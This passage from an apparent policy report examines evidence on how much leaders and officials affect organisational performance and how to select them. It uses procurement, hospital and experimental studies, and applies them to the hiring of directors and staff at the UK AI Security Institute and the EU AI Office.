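Differences between individuals can also be large below the top job. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, analysed 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. Procurement officials ran the auctions for schools, hospitals and ministries. Many bought for more than one organisation, because they changed jobs or worked for an outside agency, so the researchers could separate the official's effect from the organisation's.

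The comparison is valid only if everyone is buying the same thing. Best and colleagues used software to sort the contract descriptions into very narrow categories. They then repeated the analysis on medicines alone, where two packets of the same drug are nearly identical, and found similar results.

Officials and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in the prices paid for similar goods, in roughly equal shares. When an organisation switched from an official in the worst quarter to one in the best, its prices fell by 18% on average, and a switch in the other direction raised them by a similar amount. Low prices tended to go with fewer delays, cost overruns and complaints, so the officials who paid less were not simply buying worse goods or accepting late deliveries. Best and colleagues estimated that bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the 75th percentile would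 save about 12% of spending, or $10 billion a year.

Better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. Signs of corruption did not help predict who bought well, which suggests that skill and effort explain more of the difference than bribery does. Russia's bureaucracy ranges from very good to very bad, so the gaps between buyers may be narrower in countries where standards are more even.

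These officials were specialists who ran one process from start to finish, and few headed an organisation. Their nearest equivalent in a risk organisation is probably a lead investigator at the Chemical Safety Board or the head of a testing team at AISI. If such people differ as much as the Russian buyers did, a director's choice of team leaders could matter more than anything the director does personally.

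In the same study, a change in the rules helped most where officials were least effective. For part of each year, a rule favoured Russian-made goods by paying foreign suppliers only 85% of their winning bid. Prices fell by 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied the rule and by 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Ineffective officials ran auctions that attracted few bidders, and the rule encouraged more Russian firms to take part. The result bears on the choice between personnel and structural controls, but one purchasing rule cannot settle that choice for nuclear sites or AI models.

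### How much of it is luck?

Some leaders have good records because they happened to be in charge during good years. Suppose a company's profits each year depend entirely on a roll of the dice, and every chief stays four years. Some chiefs will get four good rolls and others four bad ones. The variance of the chiefs' averages will be a quarter of the variance of yearly profits, so a careless analyst would conclude that chiefs explain 25% of performance when they explain none. If every chief stayed ten years, the false effect would be 10%.

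Markus Fitza concluded in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014) that much of the effect earlier studies had attributed to CEOs was due to chance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (2017) that Fitza's method exaggerated the role of chance. They used a multilevel model, which estimates how much CEOs differ after allowing for the noise in each one's short record, and found an effect well above what chance would produce. Fitza answered that the effect was still mostly due to chance.

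Even if Quigley and Graffin are right about random noise, another kind of luck could still be mistaken for a chief's effect. A company may do well for the five years of one chief's term because a competitor collapsed or demand for its product grew. The advantage is real and lasts too long to look like noise, but the chief did not cause it. Janke and colleagues similarly thought that the apparent differences between hospital chiefs came from events that had affected particular hospitals in particular periods.

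The best protection against mistaking luck for skill is to check whether a person does well in more than one place. When Best and colleagues compared prices before and after an organisation switched officials, they ranked each official by the prices he or she had paid for other organisations, so luck at that organisation could not affect the ranking. To deal with noise, they also split the purchases randomly into two halves and estimated each official's effect in each half. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so only differences that appear in both count as real. Few company chiefs run several similar firms, which is one reason the argument about how much they matter has lasted so long. Some researchers study founders' deaths instead, because boards do not choose their timing.

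Outside observers do not usually make such corrections. In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich found that observers gave leaders more of the credit or blame when results were very good or very bad than when they were ordinary. AISI's leader is likely to get too much credit for its first year, because its growth was spectacular and journalists could associate it with one person. After a disaster, the head of the responsible body may get too much blame.

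Janke and colleagues found that some hospital chiefs earned persistently more than others, even after they changed hospitals. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these personal differences was 12% of average pay. But chiefs who earned more did not achieve noticeably better results on any of the measures. Boards may have mistakenly paid for reputation, or they may have paid for skills that the data did not cover, such as dealing with ministers.

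### Why disasters are too rare to count

Studies of this kind need an outcome that varies often. The Italian offices processed claims every day, but most small risk organisations exist to prevent events that rarely happen.

Suppose that an organisation oversees an activity with a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and that a better leader would cut this to 0.5%. Few management reforms could claim to halve the risk of catastrophe, so this would be a very large leader effect. To detect it, a researcher would compare years under better leaders with years under worse ones. The standard formula for the number of years needed in each group is

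n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the yearly chance of a disaster under the worse leaders and p₂ the chance under the better ones. The number 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which accepts a one-in-twenty risk of announcing a difference when none exists. The number 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist.

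With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, the working is:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85
- 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.014875
- (0.01 − 0.005)² = 0.000025
- n ≈ 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

The study would need about 4,700 organisation-years in each group, or 9,400 altogether. A hundred organisations, half of them with better leaders, would have to be observed for 94 years. In that time, about 47 disasters would occur under the worse leaders and 23 or 24 under the better ones.

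By comparison, the Italian study covered at most about 3,200 office-years and the English one about 2,400 hospital-years. Even combined, they would fall well short, and there are far fewer than 494 AI safety institutes or nuclear safety boards.

The calculation also understates the number needed, because it assumes that the researcher already knows which leaders are better. If the researcher had to guess and was right three times out of four, the group labelled "better" would have a disaster rate of 0.625% and the group labelled "worse" a rate of 0.875%. This would halve the gap between the groups and raise the number needed to about 18,700 organisation-years in each. The number would be higher still if disasters came in clusters, for example because several plants used the same faulty design.

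The mover model is also hard to apply because it requires people who have run at least two organisations whose results can be compared. Hardly anyone has led both a nuclear safety board and an AI testing institute, and there is no common scale for comparing their results.

Leaders may still affect the risk of disaster, and an effect large enough to save thousands of lives might never show up in the statistics. A term without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that a director led well. If the yearly risk were 1% under worse leaders and half that under better ones, about 95% of five-year terms would be free of disasters under the worse leaders and about 97.5% under the better ones.

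### What researchers could measure instead

Researchers could study outcomes that happen more often. The table uses the same significance level and power as before, with invented effects to show roughly how much data each measure would need.

| Outcome | Under worse leaders | Under better leaders | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster in a given year | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 organisation-years |
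| Smaller accident in a given year | 20% | 10% | 200 organisation-years |
| Recipient adopts a recommendation | 50% | 60% | 385 recommendations |
| Quality score for a report | average | 0.3 SD higher | 175 reports |

Several of these numbers are achievable, but they are based on the assumption that each recommendation or report is independent of the others. If all the reports come from two directors, even a thousand reports can show only that one director's period was better than the other's. Measuring how much directors differ in general requires many directors, and small risk organisations have had few.

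Report quality is probably the best place to start. Outside experts could score old reports without knowing who led the organisation at the time. They could judge whether the evidence in an accident investigation supports the stated cause, or check whether another team would get the same result from an AI evaluation. Secrecy is the main obstacle, because the experts would need permission to read AISI's unpublished findings.

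Time to completion is easier to measure, but it makes organisations that take on hard cases look worse. INPS dealt with this by giving complex claims more weight, and an investigation board could do the same for complex accidents. Someone would have to estimate how long each investigation should take, which is much harder than for a pension claim. Quality would also need to be checked, or a director could look good by rushing. INPS audits 5% of each office's work twice a year partly for this reason.

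The number of recommendations adopted is the measure closest to the organisation's purpose, but it is also the easiest to manipulate. A director can get a high adoption rate by asking companies only for what they already plan to do, while a bolder director may have a low rate after getting one important change accepted and nine refused. Experts could weight each recommendation by how much risk it would remove, ideally before anyone knows whether the recipient will accept it. Adoption also depends on the recipient, so a change of government or nervous executives at a company can alter the rate even if the director's work stays the same.

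A sensible study would combine several measures, because a director who games one will often score worse on another. Best and colleagues, for example, averaged six signs of poor purchasing, including delays, overruns and complaints.

Even a real rise in adoption may reduce harm only a little. Suppose that adopting one of the Chemical Safety Board's recommendations halves a plant's risk of an accident, and that a better director raises the share of plants that adopt it from 50% to 60%. Average risk across the plants would fall from 75% of its original level to 70%, a reduction of about 7%. That would be worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the halving in the disaster example and would take a very long time to detect in accident records.

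## Choosing a leader: which signs predict performance

Structured interviews and realistic work samples are among the best ways to identify good leaders in advance, but even their predictions are often wrong. Years of experience are almost useless as a guide, and a spectacular track record can mislead. Nobody has tested selection methods on the heads of small organisations that work on catastrophic risk, so the evidence comes from ordinary jobs, a laboratory experiment, grocery stores and hospitals.

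### How well common methods predict performance

Psychologists long relied on validity estimates that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated them in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and concluded that most methods predict performance less well than the field had thought. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, sets the old and new figures side by side. The last column of the table gives a low but realistic value for each method's validity, which the method should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

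| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

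In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewers score the answers against a common standard. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job. In an assessment centre, trained observers watch candidates do a set of simulated tasks, such as a difficult meeting.

A validity of 0.42 means that, of two candidates picked at random, the one who does better in a structured interview will be the better worker only about 64% of the time, if scores and performance follow the normal distribution. The one with more years of experience will be better about 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. Tests of job knowledge predict performance much better than years of experience do, so what people have learned seems to matter more than how long they have worked.

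The estimates fell mainly because earlier researchers had applied a correction too widely. Suppose a firm tests 100 applicants and hires the 50 with the highest scores. It can only observe how those 50 perform, and since they all scored fairly well, the test will look less useful than it is. Statisticians call this range restriction. Scores vary only 60% as much among the people hired as among all the applicants, so to correct for this, researchers would raise the observed validity by roughly two-thirds.

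But about 80% of validity studies test existing employees who were hired in some other way, perhaps by interview. Sackett and colleagues calculated that these employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores would, so the right correction is generally below 10%. Earlier researchers had worked out the large correction from the few studies with data on applicants and applied it to all the others. The large correction raises an observed validity of 0.25 to about 0.4, while the small one leaves it below 0.28.

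Some of the revised figures may be a little too low. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked a sound basis for one, and critics replied that range restriction can be substantial among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen if a firm was very selective and its old method closely resembled the new test, but they doubt that many studies meet both conditions. Newer data suggest an even lower figure for ability tests. A 2022 review of 113 studies from this century estimated 0.23, while the 1998 estimate came from studies at least 50 years old, mostly of manufacturing jobs. The estimate for assessment centres has since risen to 0.33, because employers mostly use them for managers, whose performance ratings are less reliable than other workers' and so need a larger correction.

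Validity also varies widely between employers. For structured interviews it typically ranges from 0.18 to 0.66, probably in part because some employers design them much more carefully than others. Combining methods also improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues estimated that six methods together, including a structured interview and an ability test, would reach a validity of 0.61, falling only to 0.56 if the ability test were given no weight.

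### What a better choice is worth

A short formula turns validity into the expected gain from choosing carefully:

expected quality = validity × expected best score among n candidates

When a panel scores five finalists, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations (SD) above the mean for candidates. Structured interview scores have a correlation of 0.42 with quality, so the expected gain in quality from choosing the top scorer rather than choosing at random is 0.42 × 1.16, or about 0.49 SD.

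| Candidates | Expected best score | Gain with a structured interview (0.42) | Gain with an unstructured interview (0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.05 | 0.48 |

A panel that chooses among five candidates using structured interviews does about as well at picking a leader as one that chooses among a hundred using informal chats. For a small organisation, improving the interview is usually much cheaper than finding 95 more candidates. In the Italian welfare offices, a manager who was one standard deviation (SD) better raised productivity by 10%, so a gain of 0.49 SD would raise it by about 5%.

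The gain is likely to be smaller for the head of a risk organisation, mainly because finalists for a top job resemble one another. Suppose earlier screening has left five people whose real quality varies half as much as that of all applicants, and the interview is as noisy as before. Its validity among them falls from 0.42 to about 0.23. The SD of their quality is also half as large, so picking the top scorer adds only about 0.13 of the original SD. The top scorer may also turn the job down, and even with the original spread and validity, the runner-up of five would bring an expected gain of only 0.21 SD.

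It is also unclear what "performance" would mean. Most of the validity studies were not about chief executives, and they often measured overall performance with a supervisor's rating. A minister might rate a director highly for avoiding embarrassing disputes with AI companies, even if a more awkward director would have prevented more harm. An interview that predicts such ratings well can therefore still favour a candidate who would prevent less harm.

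The formula could also understate the gain if a few leaders are far better than everyone else, because it assumes a normal distribution, in which such people are very rare. Some researchers have argued that performance in many jobs is lopsided, with a few stars far ahead of the rest. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013), in *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality*, replied that this pattern may result from how those researchers measured performance. Nobody has measured the performance of enough heads of risk organisations to know which pattern it follows.

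### Whether people who want to lead are good at it

An employer normally chooses among people who applied, so it never learns how the others would have done. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, avoided this problem with an experiment on 555 people at the University of Essex. They randomly assigned each manager to four teams of three, and counted a manager as good if those teams repeatedly did better than their members' individual skills would predict.

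Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was its result on the type it did worst on. The manager decided who worked on what and could see the overall score, but had to ask the workers which type was lowest. A manager one standard deviation (SD) better raised a team's score by 0.22 SD, after allowing for everyone's problem-solving skills.

Before the teams formed, everyone rated how much they wanted to be a manager on a scale from 1 to 10. In about half the sessions, the researchers gave the job to the people who wanted it most, and in the rest they drew managers by lottery. Teams under the keen managers scored 0.13 SD lower on average than teams whose managers were drawn by lottery. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and it shrank to about 0.10 SD once the researchers allowed for other differences between the teams. The researchers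 found no evidence that eager candidates make better managers.

Overconfidence may be part of the explanation. People who wanted to be in charge overrated their own performance more than others did. Among the keen managers, those who described themselves as outgoing and politically skilled got worse results from their teams and did worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Unstructured interviews tend to favour confident, sociable people, so they could easily select for these traits.

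Among managers chosen by lottery, the best predictors of performance were a test of economic decision-making skill, which had a correlation of 0.23 with managers' results, and a standard reasoning test, with a correlation of 0.22. The decision-making test is a game in which players must allocate resources well while working with a demanding set of numbers. Age, sex, personality and work experience predicted little, although the participants were 25 on average and few had worked for long.

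Weidmann and colleagues calculated that choosing managers by their decision-making scores would give managers 0.7 SD better than letting the keenest take charge. This probably overstates what an employer could gain, because most employers choose among people who want the job. Among the keen managers, results had a correlation of only 0.10 with decision-making skill, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.29 for the reasoning test. The decision-making game also resembles the experiment's main task of deciding who should work on what, so it could predict performance better there than it would elsewhere.

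A second study by the same team partly addresses that worry. At a large South American retailer, grocery store managers who scored one SD higher on the decision-making test performed 0.19 SD better and were also better at keeping goods in stock. But store managers have sales figures and an established routine, while the head of a risk organisation has to decide which dangers to study when nobody knows how likely they are. The test is a game with known numbers, so it may be a poor measure of that ability.

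### How Chile changed its hospital heads

Chile's reform is the best evidence that a better selection process can change results in a public body. After a political scandal in 2003, Congress passed a law that opened senior government posts to competition. Before then, superiors had usually appointed whomever they liked. Now the civil service advertises the post, and a recruitment firm grades every applicant against set criteria. A committee then interviews the strongest candidates and proposes three. The superior can choose any of the three, so the law kept political discretion but confined it to the last step.

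Public hospitals adopted the system at different times, so *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) compares the 88 that adopted it between 2005 and 2019 with hospitals that had not yet done so. Over the three years after a hospital switched, its death rate was about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Before the reform, 2.6% of patients died, so this is roughly two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

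Chilean rules largely prevent hospitals from improving their figures by turning away the sickest patients, because patients go to the hospital that serves their area. Muñoz and Otero also found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals or at home. The hospitals that switched had not been improving faster than the others beforehand. Afterwards, fewer of their doctors left, which may have helped patients. Muñoz and Otero suspect that the new heads kept doctors by offering perks such as flexible hours, but they have only anecdotal evidence for this.

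In 2004, 99% of hospital heads were doctors. By 2019 the figure was 53% in hospitals that had adopted the reform. The share of posts held by doctors without management training fell by 30 percentage points. Graduates in subjects such as public administration, business and engineering gained more than 20 points, and doctors who had also studied management gained about 15.

Deaths fell by about 9% under new heads who had studied management and by about 3% under those who had not, though the smaller fall could be due to chance. The courses may not have caused the difference, since able people may be more likely to take them. A hiring panel can still use the qualification as a sign of ability, but it should expect less from sending an existing director on a course.

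The reform also raised hospital heads' pay by about 25%, so Muñoz and Otero could not separate the effect of higher pay from that of open competition. The pay rise probably did not work by making people try harder, because deaths did not fall noticeably in the 13 hospitals where the existing head won the competition and stayed on.

In England, chief executives' success hardly carried over from one hospital to the next. In Chile it seems to have done so, although the evidence comes from only 78 heads who moved between hospitals. The 8% fall in deaths is firmer evidence, because it comes from comparing whole hospitals before and after the reform, without rating individual heads.

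### Specialists and generalists

The Chilean result seems to contradict the work of Amanda Goodall, who argues that organisations of experts do best under leaders who are experts themselves. Her paper *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011) found that, among leading American hospitals, those run by doctors tended to rank higher for quality. Her earlier study of research universities found that those led by more highly cited scholars later did better in research assessments.

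Goodall's hospital study compared hospitals at one point in time, so it cannot show that having doctors in charge caused the higher quality. The best hospitals may more easily attract eminent doctors who also want to manage. Her university study is stronger on this point because it measured performance after the leaders took over, but a university that is about to improve may also be better at attracting a distinguished scholar.

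The contradiction is largely explained by which doctors lost their jobs in Chile. Deaths fell by about 10% under doctors with management training and by 8% or 9% under managers without a medical degree, a difference well within the margin of error. The reform is therefore evidence against appointing specialists without management preparation, but not against appointing specialists in general. Goodall's successful doctors may well have had management experience too.

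Technical and managerial knowledge are both useful to the head of an AI testing institute. If a test finds nothing dangerous in a new model, the model may be harmless or the test may be too weak, and a head who cannot follow the argument has to trust someone else's judgement. A Chilean doctor said that medical staff can silence a hospital head who has no medical training by saying that he or she does not understand. But a brilliant researcher who cannot hire, delegate or deal with ministers may waste the staff's talents.

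The sensible first choice is a specialist who has already managed people well. If there isn't one, a good manager with a strong chief scientist is probably safer than a good scientist with no record of managing. AISI's early history fits this advice, since Hogarth was an investor who recruited experienced researchers, but one case is weak evidence.

### Why an extreme track record can mislead

Beyond a certain point, a better record can be a worse sign of future performance, which can mislead selection panels because they are drawn to candidates with spectacular results. *A normative theory of luck* traces one reason to a 1991 model by March, in which the winners of an intense competition are often people who took excessive risks and were lucky.

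A spectacular success can be a worse sign of ability than a good but unspectacular record. Suppose 100 able directors run their organisations carefully, and one succeeds spectacularly. Another 100, less able, stake everything on a single project, and ten succeed spectacularly. A panel that hires one of these eleven at random has a 10 in 11 chance of getting a gambler. If 80 of the careful directors and five of the gamblers achieved good but unspectacular results, a panel that hired at random from this group would get a careful director 94% of the time. The difference matters especially in organisations that exist to prevent rare disasters, because a reckless decision there can look successful for years.

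*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) showed that extreme success can be a bad sign even when nobody gambles. In some fields, early success makes later success more likely. A research group that lands one famous recruit through luck may find it easier to attract a second, and funders may then give it more money. Such fields produce many of the most extreme successes, but ability counts for less in them because early luck can outweigh it. Someone with a very good record in a field where success depends less on earlier success may therefore be more able than someone with an extreme record.

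*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a simulation to show that a longer record of success can be better or worse evidence of skill, depending on how luck is distributed. The simulation had 50 firms, each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A firm's performance was its skill plus an amount of luck drawn once, at the start, and kept for life. In each round, the worst-performing 10% closed and new firms replaced them. When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When a few firms could have enormous luck, the share rose at first and then fell back almost to half. In that case, firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

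But when firms drew new luck in every round, the share of skilled firms kept rising, even if enormous luck was possible. This gives a selection panel another reason to prefer several moderate successes in separate jobs to ten good years that all followed from one fortunate start.

A candidate's forecasts need the same caution. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgement. Someone who predicts a pandemic every year will be right whenever one occurs, but wrong in every other year. Organisations that work on catastrophic risk are likely to attract people known for one dramatic warning that came true. To guard against this, a panel can ask for all of a candidate's forecasts, including the wrong ones, and ask what the candidate knew when making them.

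### AISI's selection process in 2026

The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert for a director set out several selection steps. The table matches each step with the most similar method in the research. The matches are approximate because the advert describes the steps only briefly.

| Step | Most similar method | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words | Experience and self-description | 0.07 for years of experience; no estimate for statements |
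| Fireside chat | Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Take-home task | Work sample | 0.33 |
| Exercise with staff | Assessment centre | 0.33 |
| Panel interview, perhaps with a presentation or simulation | Structured interview, if all candidates get the same questions and scoring | 0.42, or 0.19 if unstructured |

Overall, the process is better than a CV followed by a conversation. The take-home task and the staff exercise let the panel see candidates do something close to the job, and several methods together should predict performance better than any one alone.

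The panel uses the results of the chat, the task and the staff exercise to support its decision and to choose what to explore at interview, but candidates cannot pass or fail any of them. If the panel asks each candidate different questions as a result, the interview becomes less structured, and its validity may fall from 0.42 towards 0.19. The panel could avoid this by scoring the task and the exercise before the interviews, fixing how much each will count, and asking everyone the same main questions before any individual ones.

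The first sift probably matters at least as much as the interview, and it uses the weakest evidence. If 100 people apply and the panel keeps the top five, those five will be about two standard deviations (SD) above average on whatever the sift measures. If that measure's correlation with job performance (its validity) is 0.1, they would perform only 0.2 SD better than the average applicant. With a validity of 0.3, they would perform 0.6 SD better. Adding a short task at this stage, scored without names or CVs, might improve the choice more than another conversation with the finalists.

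The advert asks for a "proven track record" of leading a complex, high-profile organisation. This is reasonable, since the job involves running one, but people from high-profile organisations are more likely to have extreme records. The panel should ask how much of their success candidates repeated elsewhere, and which of their risks could have ended badly. The advert is more flexible about expertise, accepting either a strong understanding of AI and its security risks or a demonstrable ability to acquire technical expertise quickly. The Chilean evidence somewhat supports this flexibility, particularly as the director leads AISI with a chief research officer.

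The process considers only people who apply. The institute offered an online information session for undecided people, which may have brought in a few reluctant candidates. The Essex experiment suggests also approaching capable people who had not thought of applying, though they should face the same assessment as everyone else.

AISI could not check within any useful time whether its own selection process predicts performance. Even if the process had a validity of 0.42, AISI would need about 42 appointments to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a new director every three years, that would take 126 years. The civil service could get an answer much sooner by keeping the scores from senior appointments across all departments and comparing them with how those people later performed.

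## Pay, hiring rules and the supply of senior staff

Even a panel that interviews well can only choose among people who are eligible to apply, want the job and are still available when the offer arrives. The EU AI Office and AISI look for many of the same specialists but hire them under very different rules. The office took about 18 months to appoint a head of its safety unit and more than two years to appoint a lead scientific adviser. AISI got permission to fill some posts without open competition. The rules probably explain the office's empty senior posts, but funding and a narrower job do more to explain why AISI is larger.

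### How the EU AI Office hires

In 2025 the EU AI Office advertised jobs paying between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax on their salaries, so this is good pay for an academic, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales leave the office little room to improve an offer to a candidate it badly wants.

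Recruits must normally be citizens of an EU country. EU institutions can make exceptions, but these are politically risky. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as chief economist, a post whose holder has a say in fines on American technology firms. She withdrew after a backlash from critics including the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The worry behind the rule matters more at the AI Office than at AISI, because the office can fine AI companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But the rule also excludes many of the people who know the most advanced models best. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that Europe has very few such experts, and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

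The office also faces pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states. Transformer reported that this pressure had slowed hiring. Baneth doubted that any written rule requires the balance and thought it was an unspoken political wish.

The hiring procedure takes months. In summer 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to apply for about 40 contract posts in enforcement, opening during 2027. Applicants had until 8 September to fill in a form, and had to register in the EU's central recruitment database. When a post opens, officials search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Applicants must pass the test to get a post, but passing does not guarantee one. The Commission can extend the one-year contracts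 to a total of six years. The recruitment depends on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop it.

Someone who applied on the last day could therefore wait between about four and fifteen months for a one-year contract. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk campaign group, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

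The safety unit still attracted some strong candidates. Its early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. At least two of the office's staff moved in the other direction, joining AISI in 2025.

### Two posts that stayed empty

When the European Commission's AI Office opened in mid-2024, the Commission had named all of the office's senior managers except the head of the safety unit and the chief scientific adviser (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office*, 2024). It appointed Matthieu Delescluse to head the safety unit in December 2025. He had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025).

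The search for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser took longer. The Commission first looked inside the EU institutions and found nobody suitable, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. It then opened the post to outsiders from 15 November to 13 December 2024 (European Commission, *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Candidates needed EU citizenship and at least 15 years' professional experience, and the basic pay was about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024).

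The experience requirement was a poor choice. Years of experience hardly predict performance, and large language models were then only about six years old, so it excluded younger researchers who had spent their whole careers working on them.

In May 2025 an official told Kroet, in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, that dozens of people had applied to be the AI Office's lead scientific advisor but the Commission was still choosing. The job eventually went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify that automated systems behave as intended. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates the appointment to when the EU began enforcing key parts of the AI Act, which suggests about August 2026. That was about 26 months after the office opened and 20 months after applications closed.

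Both posts were still empty in mid-September 2025, but the office had kept working. By then 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed its Code of Practice, which explains how makers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. The Commission had missed its May deadline for publishing the code, but an official blamed this on requests for a longer consultation. Thirteen outside experts worked on the code, so the office was not relying only on its own scientists. In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). These experts can advise on whether a model is dangerous, but office staff still have to decide what to ask them and whether to act on their advice.

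The office's total staff has grown slowly. The May 2024 plan was for 140 people, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit (Kroet 2024). The office had about 100 staff a year later and more than 125 by September 2025, when it hoped to add another 35 by the end of the year and reach about 160. In August 2026 it had only about 145, according to the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS).

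Counts of the people who oversee the most powerful models range from about 35 to just over 40, probably because some counts cover the whole safety unit and others only part of it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. The total of 145 a few days later suggests that most of the 38 had yet to arrive, or that AP had counted existing staff.

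### How AISI avoids open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the Commission, which regulates these competitions, made room for AISI. The specialists whom AISI wanted were used to moving from application to first day at work in about a week. The arrangement developed as follows:

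1. The law already allowed exceptions. Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Civil Service Commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it.
2. In 2024 AISI and its parent department made a case for using this power. They argued that the team had an urgent goal and needed AI skills that the rest of government lacked.
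3. The Commission tried out "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people within agreed limits. The limits covered the type of role and the way AISI recruited for it, including both technical and behavioural interviews.
4. AISI reported regularly on its use of the approvals, and the Commission monitored whether it was meeting the conditions.
5. Once the Commission trusted the process, it raised the number of exceptions the department could use. It has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

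The Commission was describing its own success, and its account includes no figures for how many people AISI hired this way, how much time this saved or how well the recruits performed. The approvals also came too late to explain AISI's first burst of hiring in 2023. They may have helped AISI keep growing after the excitement of the Bletchley summit had passed.

AISI can also pay more than the civil service usually does. Staff below its senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times. That is roughly what the Commission offered its lead scientific adviser and well above the $120,000 maximum in the EU office's adverts, although low taxes on EU salaries narrow the gap in take-home pay. Many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". Someone who gives up $2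 million a year for AISI's maximum salary takes a pay cut of about 90%. Few people would do that for long, so AISI depends on quickly replacing those who leave.

### What a fast exception risks

Open competition gives qualified strangers a chance and makes it harder for managers or ministers to hand public jobs to their friends. It can also improve results, as Chile's hospital reform suggests.

AISI's conditions mainly guard against hiring someone incompetent. A demanding technical interview will expose a weak candidate, but it can't show whether somebody better would have applied if AISI had advertised the job. If an institute hires mostly through its staff's contacts, its employees may come from the same few companies and overlook the same risks. They may also find it awkward to criticise former employers whose models they now test.

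The Commission publishes only the exceptions to open competition that it approves at Pay Band 2, the civil service grade for directors, and above. Most researchers are probably below that grade, so outsiders cannot see which of them were hired without a competition.

The European Commission met similar objections when it made a quick appointment. In June 2026 it named Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive on the supervisory board of Siemens, as its first special envoy for AI, an unpaid post separate from the AI Office. The Commission said it had checked thoroughly for conflicts of interest and that he would suspend his membership of a Google Cloud advisory board, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission ernennt erstmals KI-Sonderbeauftragten*. The choice still drew questions about such conflicts, as Euronews reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026).

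Fast exceptions to hiring rules are easiest to defend for technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, because colleagues can check their work, and harder to defend for directors, because a bad choice of director affects everyone. AISI seems to have limited such exceptions sensibly, since it advertised its top job openly in June 2026.

### Why non-profits say they cannot find leaders

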